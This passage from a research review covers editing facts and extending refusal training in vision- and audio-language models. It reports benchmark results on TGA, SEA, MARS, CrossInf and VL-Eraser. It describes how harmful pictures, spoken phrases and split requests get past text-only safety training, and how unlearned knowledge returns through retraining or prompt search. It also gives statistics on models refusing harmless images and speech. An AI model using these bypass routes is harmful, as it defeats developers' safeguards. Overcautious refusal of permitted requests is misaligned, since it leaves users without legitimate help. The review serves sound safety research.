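- Fine-tuning changes the last layer of the backbone.
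- IKE leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt.
- MEND uses a separately trained network to convert the fine-tuning gradient into a more selective weight change.
- ROME works as described above.
- SERAC stores the edits and sends relevant questions to a second model.

The table shows scores out of 100 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns come from questions with pictures. They measure how well the model kept its answers to unrelated questions and to the same question about another subject, such as the author of a different book.

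| Method | New answer, asked by name | New answer, asked with a picture | Unrelated questions | Same question, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 88.5 | 57.9 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 14.4 |

ROME nearly always changed the typed answer but usually not the answer when the book was shown in a picture, as one would expect if LLaVA recognises the book after the edited layer. The low scores for fine-tuning and IKE in the last two columns suggest that these methods partly made the model answer "William Gibson" to any question about an author, which would by itself produce their perfect transfer scores. MEND gives the best evidence of real transfer, since about two thirds of its effect carried over to pictures and it left most unrelated answers unchanged.

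The older experiments in *MC-MKE* edited each link separately and checked whether answers to the other kinds of question stayed consistent with the change. They used only facts that the models already got right and pictures that the models could identify. After a fact edit, the model should give the new answer when the question comes with a picture. After an identity edit, which makes the model call the pictured entity by another name, its answers to questions about the picture should fit the new entity. The table gives results for InstructBLIP.

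| Method | Fact edit succeeds | Picture question agrees | Unrelated facts kept | Identity edit succeeds | Facts follow new identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, backbone | 99.5% | 90.4% | 4.0% | 98.5% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning, connector | 91.8% | 87.6% | 4.2% | 89.6% | 38.1% |
| MEND, backbone | 66.5% | 55.9% | 79.3% | 88.6% | 9.5% |
| IKE | 81.1% | 73.7% | 94.2% | 68.3% | 49.1% |
| SERAC | 99.5% | 90.4% | 89.5% | 98.5% | 9.1% |

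After fine-tuning, the model was again highly consistent but lost almost all unrelated facts, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. SERAC did far better than in the test by Fang and colleagues, who blame its failure there on training with text alone. In *MC-MKE*, the component that chose between the models was trained on images as well as text.

*MC-MKE* also paired its typed questions with a black image, which explains how changing only the connector could alter the answer to a typed question. Without an image, the model would return to the old fact. The black image makes *MC-MKE* an easier test of transfer, because the edit already applies to a model that is processing an image.

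### Edits that change who is in the picture

The last column of the *MC-MKE* table shows that a model can give a picture a new name without connecting the picture to facts about the entity with that name. *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that such an edit can also make the model answer typed questions wrongly. For example, a model edited to identify a photograph of Taylor Swift as Adele may answer "Adele" when someone types "What is Taylor Swift's full name?" because it has learned to connect the two singers instead of connecting the photograph to Adele.

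Wu and colleagues tested for this confusion and for two related failures. In the first, the model still gives Swift's birthplace when shown the photograph, which means the old identity link has survived. In the second, it fails to give Adele's birthplace because the new link is too weak to support other questions. The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5 after fine-tuning different parts of the model.

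| Part changed | Picture gets new name | Typed question gets wrong name | Picture leads to old entity's facts | Picture leads to new entity's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Deep backbone layers | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Shallow backbone layers | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Visual components | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |

The unedited model scores 92.2 for the old facts and 40.4 for the new ones, so the scoring must be lenient or many of the paired entities must share the same answers. The changes in score are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Editing deep layers raised the confusion score by 73 points, although the edit looked successful when the model only had to name the person. Editing the visual components did not affect answers to typed questions, which bypass those components. Even after that edit, the model often gave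 the old entity's facts when shown the picture.

These results match the account of late recognition. Wu and colleagues found that confusion rose slowly across the first layers they edited and steeply from the middle layers on. They suggest that the model has identified the person in the picture by that point, so a later edit can only change its output about that person. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a related transfer, from pictures to text, by checking whether a model that has learned to recognise something can describe its appearance without an image.

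An edit to the identity link may also depend on the wrong part of the picture. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model classified photographs of birds as land birds or water birds. The researchers corrected 500 of its mistakes one after another, then tested it on other photographs of the same species.

After fine-tuning, the model was right 85.2% of the time overall but only 60.9% for water birds in front of water, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. LiveEdit, which adjusts internal states instead of weights, scored 83.8% overall and 67.7% for land birds in front of water. Removing the background raised the overall score to 87.8% for fine-tuning and 92.4% for LiveEdit.

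Oddly, fine-tuning did worst on water birds in their usual surroundings, possibly because the edits all came from the model's own mistakes. If the model had often mistaken land birds near water for water birds, correcting those mistakes could have taught it to answer "land" whenever it saw water. Whatever the cause, one photograph per subject is too few to show that an edit works for images, including when the edit was made in text.

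### Edited facts in pictures that the model draws

Some models can produce images as well as read them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited such models in text and tested whether the new facts appeared in their pictures. For example, a model edited in text to make apples blue should produce a blue apple when asked for a picture of one. Because this tests only image output, it does not show how an edited model would answer a question about a photograph.

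The UniKE benchmark has 2,971 edit subjects. Of these, 964 have edits to visible attributes, such as colour or shape, and 2,007 have edits to relations, such as a person's occupation. The prompts for the pictures never state the old or the new answer. A separate vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the edited fact.

The table gives the results for PMET, a locate-then-edit method like ROME. In the last two columns, the edited model first generated information about the subject, and the picture prompt then included that text.

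| Model | New fact in text answer | New fact in picture | New fact in written reasoning | New fact in picture after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2% | 11.4% | 52.0% | 16.0% |

The text measure can overstate success because it checks only the first token of the answer. Success rates are lower in written reasoning than in text answers, which shows that many edits fail in text when the wording changes. They drop again between the reasoning and the picture. This second drop is smallest in Ovis-U1, which produced about half as many correct pictures after reasoning as correct statements.

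The attribute edits were tested in up to four stages of difficulty, with prompts that asked for the object alone, then in a realistic setting, then in a scene with several objects, and finally for something made from it or a direct use of it. Between the first two stages, success in text answers fell by roughly 70%, although the prompt still named the object. Mentions of the new fact in written reasoning fell by only about a tenth between those stages, and by about a quarter between the first stage and the last. Pictures generated after reasoning were correct 35% to 40% less often in the later stages than in the first. Much of the edited knowledge was therefore still available in text, but only with the right prompt.

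To explain the failures in pictures, Gao and colleagues measured how far the edit moved the vectors that the language component passes towards the image generator. The relative change was 8% in Ovis-U1, 26% in OmniGen2 and 53% in BLIP3o-4B. They attribute the weak signal in Ovis-U1 partly to a fixed layer that compresses these vectors, but they measured the 8% before that layer, so the layer cannot have caused it. After the layer, the edit had changed the average direction of the vectors by the same amount as in OmniGen2, which has no such layer. The results better support the finding that a larger change does not guarantee a correct picture, since most edits also failed to appear in pictures from BLIP3o-4B, where the change was largest.

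### Facts learned from text and asked aloud

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that facts a model learns from text often do not carry over to spoken questions, even though those questions still contain the subject's name. In *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on typed questions and answers covering 14,267 facts. The model then gave exactly the right answer to 91.9% of the typed questions, but to only 15.2% when a synthetic voice read them. For example, it named Topeka as the capital of Kansas when asked in writing, but Manhattan, another city in the state, when asked aloud.

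Mishearing could account for some of the gap, because many of the questions concern obscure people and works. Hsu and colleagues tested how much information about a spoken question was present in the model's internal state by comparing that state with those for 600 typed questions. After they subtracted the average state for each format, the closest typed question was the right one 50.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% by chance. The internal state therefore contained a good deal of information about the question, even though the model rarely gave the right answer.

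Refusals carried over much better in the same model. Foo and Lee found that a refusal direction fitted on typed requests worked almost as well as one fitted on speech. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-Omni's developers trained it on speech and text together, which would have linked spoken requests to its existing refusals. Hsu and colleagues added their facts afterwards, with no further speech training. It may also matter that refusal training is broader than editing facts. If these explanations are right, safety changes that a developer makes in text after release, especially narrow ones, are at particular risk of failing in speech.

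The experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and its result may not hold for ROME or similar methods. For an edit made with those methods to carry over to speech, the spoken name would have to produce a key close to the typed name's key in the edited layer. Hsu and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

### Edits made through speech

Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, adapted the locate-then-edit approach to spoken prompts in Qwen2-Audio. For causal tracing, they used software to find the part of a recording that contained the subject's name, added noise to that part, then restored the clean states in groups of neighbouring layers. Both the audio encoder and the backbone contributed to the right answer.

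They then edited 500 facts, such as the capital of France, each presented as a spoken sentence for the model to complete. The table shows the results of editing a single layer in each part.

| Part edited | Prefers new answer | Also in paraphrases | Other subjects unchanged | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.18 | 29.09 |
| Audio encoder | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.34 | 71.36 |
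| Backbone | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.64 | 64.10 |
| Both | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.72 | 77.60 |

The paper describes the combined score as a mean, but the figures match the harmonic mean, which penalises a low score on any one measure. The single-layer tests restored the original weights after each edit, so they do not show how well the model would handle many edits at once.

Chung and colleagues call the backbone edits "text" edits after the part of the model they changed, but the prompts in these tests were spoken. The score of 64.10 shows that changing the backbone can alter answers to spoken questions. This is indirect evidence that an edit based on a typed prompt could carry over to speech, but the score doesn't measure how well it would.

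The audio encoder's higher score is not enough reason to edit facts there, because anyone who types the question could still get the old answer. The encoder edit might also work by changing how the model recognises the spoken name, which would alter the identity link rather than the fact. The scores cannot rule this out because they cover rewordings of the same fact and the same relation for other subjects, but not other facts about the same subject. If the model also gave wrong answers about France's language or currency, it might no longer be recognising "France".

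*SAKE*, a benchmark by Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), deliberately edits the link between a sound and its identity. One edit makes a model identify a frog's call as a dog's, and others change how it identifies a speaker's gender, emotion or language. The researchers made 1,200 such edits in each of three audio-language models. Every method that changed the model's parameters succeeded at least 95% of the time on the edited recording itself.

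The edits mostly did not carry over to related facts. A model edited to identify the frog in a recording as a dog should also describe the animal as an omnivore rather than an insect-eater. After edits to the backbone, the models answered such questions correctly only 17% to 32% of the time, about the same as the 27.5% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning of the connector, they answered correctly 50% to 55% of the time. As with pictures, related facts changed to match the new identity more often when the edited component came before the backbone.

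However, connector edits generalised less well. They worked on 76% to 86% of reworded questions and new recordings with the same attribute, while fine-tuning the last layer of the backbone worked on 93% or more. Connector edits also left all answers to typed questions unchanged. This is useful for correcting how a model interprets audio, but if a developer wanted to change a fact everywhere, the model would still give the old answer to typed questions.

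## Methods that extend text-based safety to other inputs

Harmful images and recordings are harder to collect than harmful sentences, and each one needs a matching question and a safe answer. Several groups have therefore tried to extend text-based safety to other inputs using little or no multimodal safety data.

*Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TGA, a method that brings images closer to related text while the model learns to use images. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) creates synthetic vectors that stand in for harmful images and sounds. MARS, by D'Incà and colleagues, strengthens a text-derived refusal direction each time the model runs. CrossInf, by Balaji and colleagues, limits unlearning to the parts of the backbone that most affect the other kind of input. None of the four methods addresses edited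 facts.

| Method | Data it needs beyond text | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| TGA | About 1.2 million ordinary images, most with questions and answers | The whole model, as it learns to use images |
| SEA | None | Weights after the encoder |
| MARS | 8 to 128 plain coloured images | Internal states at one layer, each time the model runs |
| CrossInf | About 50 examples of the other input type | Selected blocks of the backbone |

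### Aligning images with text during training

Xu and colleagues first measured how much less safe vision-language models were with images than with text. They collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and used a model to caption each one. They asked the vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. LLaVA-1.6 avoided a harmful answer for 51.9% of the gun captions but only 2.0% of the gun pictures.

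A picture and its caption produced quite different internal states in the layers where refusals arise. When the researchers added the caption's average state to the picture's states, the model avoided harmful answers more often, especially when they did so in those layers. TGA tries to build this alignment into the model:

1. For each training image, one model writes a caption and another retrieves a related text from a large collection.
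2. The model in training processes the caption alone, which gives target states for every layer.
3. It then processes the retrieved text, the image and an instruction together, and training pulls the image's states towards the targets.

Let I, C and R be the average states for the image, the caption and the retrieved text in a given layer. The alignment loss, which Xu and colleagues add to the usual cross-entropy, is the sum over all layers of:

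−cos(I, C) + log(1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C)))

The first term rewards similarity between the image and its caption. The second term rewards greater similarity between the image and the caption than between the retrieved text and the caption, so that the model does not simply copy the retrieved text. The loss uses averages, so it may do little for a hazard that fills only a small part of the image, unless the caption mentions it.

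Averaged over the seven categories, the TGA model avoided harmful answers for 21% of the pictures. The rate was 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which uses the same Mistral-7B language model, and 13% for a model trained with the unlearning method of Chakraborty and colleagues. TGA also kept or slightly improved performance on most ordinary vision tests. However, it still failed on most harmful pictures, even in its best category, guns, where it avoided harmful answers for 31%. Part of the reason is that Mistral-7B itself avoided harmful answers for only 34% of the captions. TGA transferred about 63% of that text-based safety to pictures.

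TGA's result is harder to interpret because the model also receives the retrieved text when answering questions. The collection includes 5,000 harmful texts, so a harmful word can reach the backbone as ordinary text tokens. But the retrieved text doesn't fully explain the result. Adding it to LLaVA-1.5 barely improved that model's safety, and a version of TGA without it was still safer than LLaVA-1.5.

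It is also debatable whether a model should refuse to describe a picture of a beer or a cigarette. Xu and colleagues count such refusals as successes, and their general vision tests do not measure whether the model also refuses to describe similar but harmless pictures. TGA is also hard to apply to a finished model because it replaces the original multimodal training, which took 64 GPUs in this study.

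### Synthetic images and sounds

Lu and colleagues start from the idea that a training image does not have to look like anything to a person, as long as the model interprets it as the harmful object. SEA therefore skips the image and optimises the vectors that the encoder would have produced. For a written request about making a bomb, it works as follows:

1. A language model finds the harmful phrase and replaces it with "this product", which makes the question harmless on its own.
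2. The encoder processes a blank image, and its output E becomes the starting point.
3. Gradient descent adjusts E, with the model frozen, until the model describes the "image" as showing a bomb and gives a randomly chosen answer about its style.
4. Safety training pairs E with the harmless-sounding question and the safe answer from the original text dataset.

With P as the connector, step 3 minimises:

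L(E) = −½ · [log p(description | question about content, P(E)) + log p(style | question about style, P(E))]

For video and audio, the process starts from a blank video or a silent clip. Each example takes at most 24 seconds on one consumer graphics card. When Lu and colleagues reworded the question about each example's content, the models still gave the intended description for 88% of the synthetic images, 70% of the videos and 97% of the sounds.

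They trained one model for each input type on 3,000 text examples, with and without the synthetic vectors. The table shows the share of answers after refusal training that GPT-4o-mini judged unsafe.

| Test | No safety training | Text only | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B: picture with the harmful phrase written on it | 62.8% | 37.7% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B: video ending with the phrase in writing | 69.2% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
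| Qwen2-Audio: phrase spoken, rest of the request typed | 24.1% | 21.4% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio: whole request spoken | 7.7% | 4.8% | 2.2% |

Text-only training hardly helped when the harmful phrase was spoken and the typed question was harmless. Pairing a harmful photograph with a vague question splits the request in a similar way, and this also made much of the text training ineffective in the study by Hu and colleagues.

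SEA even outperformed training on 3,000 real image-text pairs from VLGuard, which left 11.2% of answers unsafe on the image test in the table. Lu and colleagues suggest that the optimised vectors represent the harmful content more clearly than real photographs do. SEA may also benefit from the wording of its training questions, which begin by saying that the image shows an activity or product, much like the questions in MM-SafetyBench, the source of the image test. Hu and colleagues attributed text training's poor results on that benchmark partly to this unfamiliar phrasing. Testing SEA on differently worded questions would show how much of its advantage comes from the vectors.

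Refusal training with SEA lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on MME, a general vision test, from 1,486 to 1,114. Text-only refusal training lowered it almost as much, to 1,157, so most of the drop did not depend on the synthetic images. Using DPO instead kept the score at 1,463 but left 23.2% of answers unsafe on the hardest image test.

### Strengthening refusals at run time

MARS leaves the weights unchanged. D'Incà and colleagues first compute a refusal direction d from 100 harmful and 100 harmless text prompts, keeping only those that the model refused or answered as expected. The raw direction is a poor guide for images because, as an earlier section described, even safe images project strongly onto it. To correct for this, MARS averages the internal states for randomly coloured images and subtracts that average, μ, from the state h of each new input:

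h_c = h − μ

If h_c points towards refusal, meaning that h_c·d is greater than 0, MARS adds a push in that direction:

new state = h + r·d

Here r is the distance from h_c to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts that the model answered and one for those it refused. If h_c·d is not above zero, the state stays the same. This is a simplified form of the published formula. The value of h_c·d determines only whether the state is pushed, so a safe image with a value just above zero can get as large a push as a clearly harmful one.

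MARS selects the layer with a scoring procedure that uses text prompts and μ. It steers only the first token of the model's answer. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

D'Incà and colleagues asked five models to describe safe and unsafe images from the ViSU dataset and counted refusal phrases. They compared MARS with SASA, which trains a safety classifier on multimodal data and triggers a fixed refusal. Each cell gives refusals for safe images, then for unsafe ones.

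| Model | Original | MARS | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.1% / 18.2% | 1.3% / 43.3% | 71.1% / 90.0% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1% / 0.2% | 7.3% / 68.1% | 15.2% / 64.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5% / 11.2% | 10.3% / 70.4% | 4.9% / 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% / 14.2% | 2.2% / 78.5% | 2.5% / 20.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% / 22.9% | 0.6% / 51.1% | 13.7% / 65.1% |

MARS separated safe from unsafe images far better than the original models did, although its refusal direction came entirely from text. Subtracting μ was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and 97.1% of the unsafe ones.

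The results for video varied more. In a test that pairs unsafe videos with harmless-sounding questions, MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusals from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%. With a different method, SASA, InternVL3.5's refusals reached 76.9%, so the model could detect many of these dangers. D'Incà and colleagues did not test audio.

MARS also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models lost no accuracy. The refusal rates do not show the damage to Qwen3.5, because it refused almost no safe images.

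The method strengthens a refusal direction that the model must already have, so it could be limited on poorly trained models. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text prompts, but a direction computed from those 33 raised its refusal rate on unsafe images in ViSU by 28 percentage points.

### Choosing which blocks to unlearn

CrossInf keeps the three-term unlearning loss from the earlier experiments but applies it to only part of the backbone. It divides the backbone into blocks, where each block is one component in one layer, such as the query matrix in layer 15. Training changes a block through its two LoRA matrices, A and B.

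To choose the blocks, Balaji and colleagues adapted influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change a model's loss on another example. For image unlearning that should also protect against typed requests, the procedure is:

1. Take 100 harmful image examples from the unlearning data and 50 text examples as a probe set.
2. For each example and block, compute the gradients for A and B and keep only their lengths. This gives a vector of two numbers, vⱼ for image example j and uᵢ for text example i.
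3. Compute a score for each block.
4. Unlearn with images alone, changing only the k% of blocks with the highest scores.

The influence score of a block is:

S = the sum over all i and j of |uᵢᵀ C⁻¹ vⱼ|, where C = (the average of vⱼvⱼᵀ) + λI

C adjusts for the typical size of the image gradients, and the constant λ keeps the calculation stable. A high score is meant to identify a block through which image unlearning strongly affects the model's response to text. The score does not show whether this effect is in the right direction, because the calculation discards the directions of the gradients and the sign of each term. A block can score highly even if an image example and a text example would push it in opposite directions.

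The table compares CrossInf with unlearning in all blocks. Both methods were trained on images and tested on the 72 typed questions from the earlier experiment. CrossInf used half the blocks in LLaVA-1.5 and 30% in the other models.

| Model | Unsafe, all blocks → CrossInf | No refusal phrase, all blocks → CrossInf |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 13.9% → 1.4% | 40.3% → 43.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.8% → 0.0% | 3.1% → 5.9% |
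| IDEFICS | 9.7% → 0.0% | 31.9% → 27.8% |

For LLaVA-1.5, unsafe answers fell from 10 to 1, but answers without a refusal became slightly more common, and many of these were incoherent. The comparison does not show that the influence score matters, since changing a random half of the blocks might work just as well.

After unlearning with text, CrossInf reduced the unsafe rate on the varied typographic images to 0% in all three models, according to Llama Guard 4. But at k = 30, LLaVA-1.5 still answered 47% of those images without refusing, compared with 69% after ordinary unlearning. At k = 50, the setting behind the 1.4% result, the rate was 62.5%. InstructBLIP did best at k = 10, with 13.5% non-refusals, but at k = 30 it reached 63.5%, worse than after ordinary unlearning. A developer would therefore have to choose k before knowing which attack to expect.

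Some answers may be unsafe even when the measured unsafe rate is 0%, because Llama Guard 4 missed 74% of the unsafe answers that models gave after unlearning, judged against human labels. If it misses each unsafe answer independently at that rate, it would miss all of a set of ten about 5% of the time. The true unsafe rate on roughly 100 images could therefore be several percent.

The scoring takes less than two minutes and adds 4% to 9% to the training time. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP kept their accuracy on ordinary image questions. IDEFICS, which had dropped to 11.5% after ordinary unlearning, scored 31.7% with CrossInf.

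CrossInf still needs a small probe set in the other input type, although it never trains on those examples. In *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026) also use more than text data, guiding text-based unlearning with feedback from the full vision-language model. They found that a fact that the backbone alone had forgotten could return when the full model received an image.

### Training directly on images

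The alternative is to collect multimodal examples and train on them, but comparisons so far do not show that this is always better. SEA beat VLGuard on a benchmark that resembled SEA's training questions, and MARS beat SASA on some models but did much worse on others. Real data covers only the situations that someone thought to collect, and a method trained on it can transfer poorly. For example, SASA had a 71% refusal rate for safe images on Gemma-3.

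Unlearning with images can also disrupt recognition while leaving the facts intact, as seems to have happened in the first task of Guang and colleagues. *VL-Eraser* (2026) tests for this by asking the same questions in text and by restoring the original connector after unlearning. If the answers return, the unlearning has only broken the link between images and the backbone. The study concludes that conventional methods tend to break this link and leave the forgetting incomplete.

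*VL-Eraser* proposes copying the unwanted knowledge into a separate set of LoRA matrices and then subtracting them from the model. Papernotes' *VL-Eraser*, a third-party summary, gives the change to each feed-forward network as:

W_new = W − L·P

L is the learned LoRA matrix, and P is a projection that removes the directions used by images the model should remember. For those images, P·h is close to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. For images the model should forget, training makes L·P·h resemble W·h, so subtracting it should cancel the output.

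One part of the training loss compares only the directions of L·P·h and W·h, not their lengths, so it cannot guarantee that they cancel. The method also relies on cross-entropy training to make L reproduce the unwanted knowledge. Perfect cancellation would delete everything the network contributes for that image, including information the model should keep.

According to Papernotes, the method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice image questions about the people to be forgotten from 51.2% to 26.2%, while gradient ascent lowered it to 39.4%. Accuracy for the people to be remembered fell from 47.9% to 43.4% with the projection and to 36.6% without it. The summary also reports a larger advantage over other methods on text questions, which is the more relevant result for transfer.

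Some researchers change the image encoder instead. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, argue that unlearning in the backbone leaves the visual representation of a subject intact, and they use reinforcement learning to remove it from the encoder. The survey *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods of this type. These methods may stop a model from recognising a face, but typed questions bypass the encoder.

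### Refusing harmless images and speech

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the steering vectors used to strengthen refusals can also make models refuse more harmless requests. The 10% of safe images that InternVL3.5 refused under MARS are an example. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) describes similar problems after unlearning, with models that refuse too much, invent details or produce broken text.

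For audio, *AOR-Bench* measures how often models refuse speech that sounds harmful on its own but is harmless given the background. A threatening line might come from a video game or a stage show. The benchmark has 50 background scenes with 10 spoken lines each, and variations in voice, emotion and speed bring the total to 3,000 clips. In a check of 10% of the benchmark, people judged 92% of the lines harmful on their own and 95% of the complete clips harmless.

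The researchers tested 12 models and summarised each with a balance score M. Let O be the share of harmless clips that the model refuses, and T the share of the same spoken lines that it refuses without the background. Then:

M = 2T(1 − O) / (T + 1 − O)

Solving for T shows how much the background changed each model's refusals. The table gives the published values of O and the values of T calculated from M.

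| Model | Refused with harmless background (O) | Refused as speech alone (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3 | 43.8% | 55.6% |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8% | 83.4% |

GPT-Audio refused about as often with the harmless background as without it. Kimi-Audio and Qwen2-Audio distinguished the two cases much better. When the researchers added a written description of the background, every model refused fewer harmless clips. As with children's voices in *VoxSafeBench*, models often fail to use information in audio that they would use if it were written down.

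These results suggest that strengthening refusals in audio-language models would be risky. A system prompt that emphasised safety raised refusals of the harmless clips, in some cases to 100%. A prompt that asked the model to reason about the background before deciding lowered GPT-Audio's refusals of these clips from 43% to 18%. The published comparison does not show whether the model also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

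The researchers also tried the reverse of MARS on three open models, subtracting a refusal direction to make them less cautious. Refusals of harmless clips fell, but so did refusals of harmful speech, and the balance score got worse. A single direction may not separate harmful from harmless clips when they differ in background sounds that the model barely uses.

### Which repairs could remove knowledge

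TGA, SEA and MARS make a model refuse more often, but none is designed to remove knowledge from it. This is clearest for MARS, because anyone who runs an open model without its extra step gets the original behaviour back. TGA is meant to trigger refusals the language model has already learned, and SEA trains the model to give safe answers to more kinds of input.

CrossInf could in principle remove harmful content from a model instead of only suppressing it, but its tests, like earlier tests of the same loss, cannot distinguish removal from stronger suppression. CrossInf suggests that unlearning is more complete when it changes parameters that govern harmful content in both input types, but this remains a hypothesis.

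VL-Eraser has the strongest claim to removing unwanted knowledge, because it is designed to isolate and delete that knowledge and was tested with text as well as images. But the tests used fictional people whose details the researchers had taught the model shortly before, and the results of Chew and colleagues suggest that real facts would be harder to remove.

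## What must be tested before claiming that a capability was removed

A developer who says that a model has lost a capability may mean only that it declines typed requests, or may mean that nobody can restore the capability with a few hours of training, which is much harder to show. The table lists four claims in order of strength. For an unlearned fact, "refuses" means that the model does not give the fact.

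| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses in text | Typed requests in varied wording, with human checks of the scoring | A picture or recording gets an answer |
| It refuses in every tested input type | The same requests in each form, with proof that the model understood them | An untested form gets an answer |
| It does not reveal the knowledge under indirect questions | Paraphrases, multi-step questions, yes-or-no questions and clues, in each form | Further training brings the knowledge back |
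| Nobody can restore it cheaply by further training | Retraining attempts, compared with a model that never had the knowledge | A more expensive attempt succeeds |

Refusals show only that a capability is suppressed, even when the tests cover many kinds of input. Testing for removal starts with trying to bring the capability back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a scale that runs from suppressed behaviour through weakened internal representations to true forgetting, and it places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level. *SoK* (2025) calls suppression the more pragmatic goal, because permanent erasure is hard to guarantee and may damage the rest of the model. Suppression is a reasonable choice for many products, as long as the developer doesn't describe it as removal.

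### What indirect questions bring out

*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* shows how much the result can depend on the question. The researchers chose ten celebrities whom Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually recognised in photographs, then tried 13 methods of making it forget three of them. They asked for the name directly, reworded the question, gave the name and asked whether it matched the photograph, and repeated the original question with a clue. The clue for the football manager Alex Ferguson described a veteran coach of competitive teams.

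The table gives the share of correct answers for the original model and five of the methods.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded | Yes or no | With a clue | People to be kept, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 81.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 2.0% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 40.6% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 25.3% | 88.7% | 32.7% | 21.3% |
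| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.3% | 99.1% |

SLUG seems to have removed nearly everything when judged by the direct question alone, but the model still confirmed 89% of the names. RMU did badly on the direct question and very well on the reworded one, so testing a single wording can overstate or understate how much was removed. Gradient ascent scored zero on every question, but it also left the model unable to name anyone it was supposed to remember.

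Two of these tests need better controls. In the yes-or-no test, the correct answer was always yes. The linking test by Sun and colleagues has the same weakness. Adding questions with wrong names would separate recognition from a tendency to say yes. In the other test, a clue can give away part of the answer, and clues helped the original model too. The control should be the same clue beside a photograph of someone else.

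HFRU, the image-encoder method of Jia and colleagues, passed all four tests, and the model could still recognize the other faces. All four tests used photographs, so the results support the third claim for photographs but not for typed questions, which bypass the encoder.

Researchers can also search automatically for prompts that bring back an answer. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model unlearned with DPO produced almost none of the forgotten text on three subjects. An automatic search still succeeded 40% of the time on one subject and 80% on another. This result is hard to interpret because the same search never succeeded on the original model.

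### What relearning tests can show

Retraining a model on a fact it was meant to forget proves little by itself, because the same training would teach the fact to a model that had never known it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that edited models needed one to three training steps to reach a 90% probability of producing a memorised secret, depending on which part of the model had been edited. The unedited model needed two, so step counts this small can't show how much an edit removed. A classifier that read the model's activations gave better evidence, because it still detected the memorisation perfectly after the edit.

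Researchers can avoid this problem by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the others. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) unlearned a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with five methods, retrained the model on 10% or 30% of the set, and tested it only on the rest. Accuracy recovered substantially. If nobody could infer the remaining facts from the retraining data, the model must have kept them.

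The experiment with celebrity photographs did not separate the facts in this way. The researchers retrained each model on photographs of the three forgotten people, labelled with the original model's answers, and tested it on other photographs of them. Retraining on 1% of the photographs, roughly a dozen, undid more than 80% of SLUG's effect, while MMUnlearner's effect lasted until the share reached 50%. Some methods are therefore much easier to reverse than others, but the experiment does not show how much recognition survived, because a model that had never seen these people might also learn three names from a dozen labelled photographs.

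The choice of retraining data matters as well, and seemingly harmless data can be enough:

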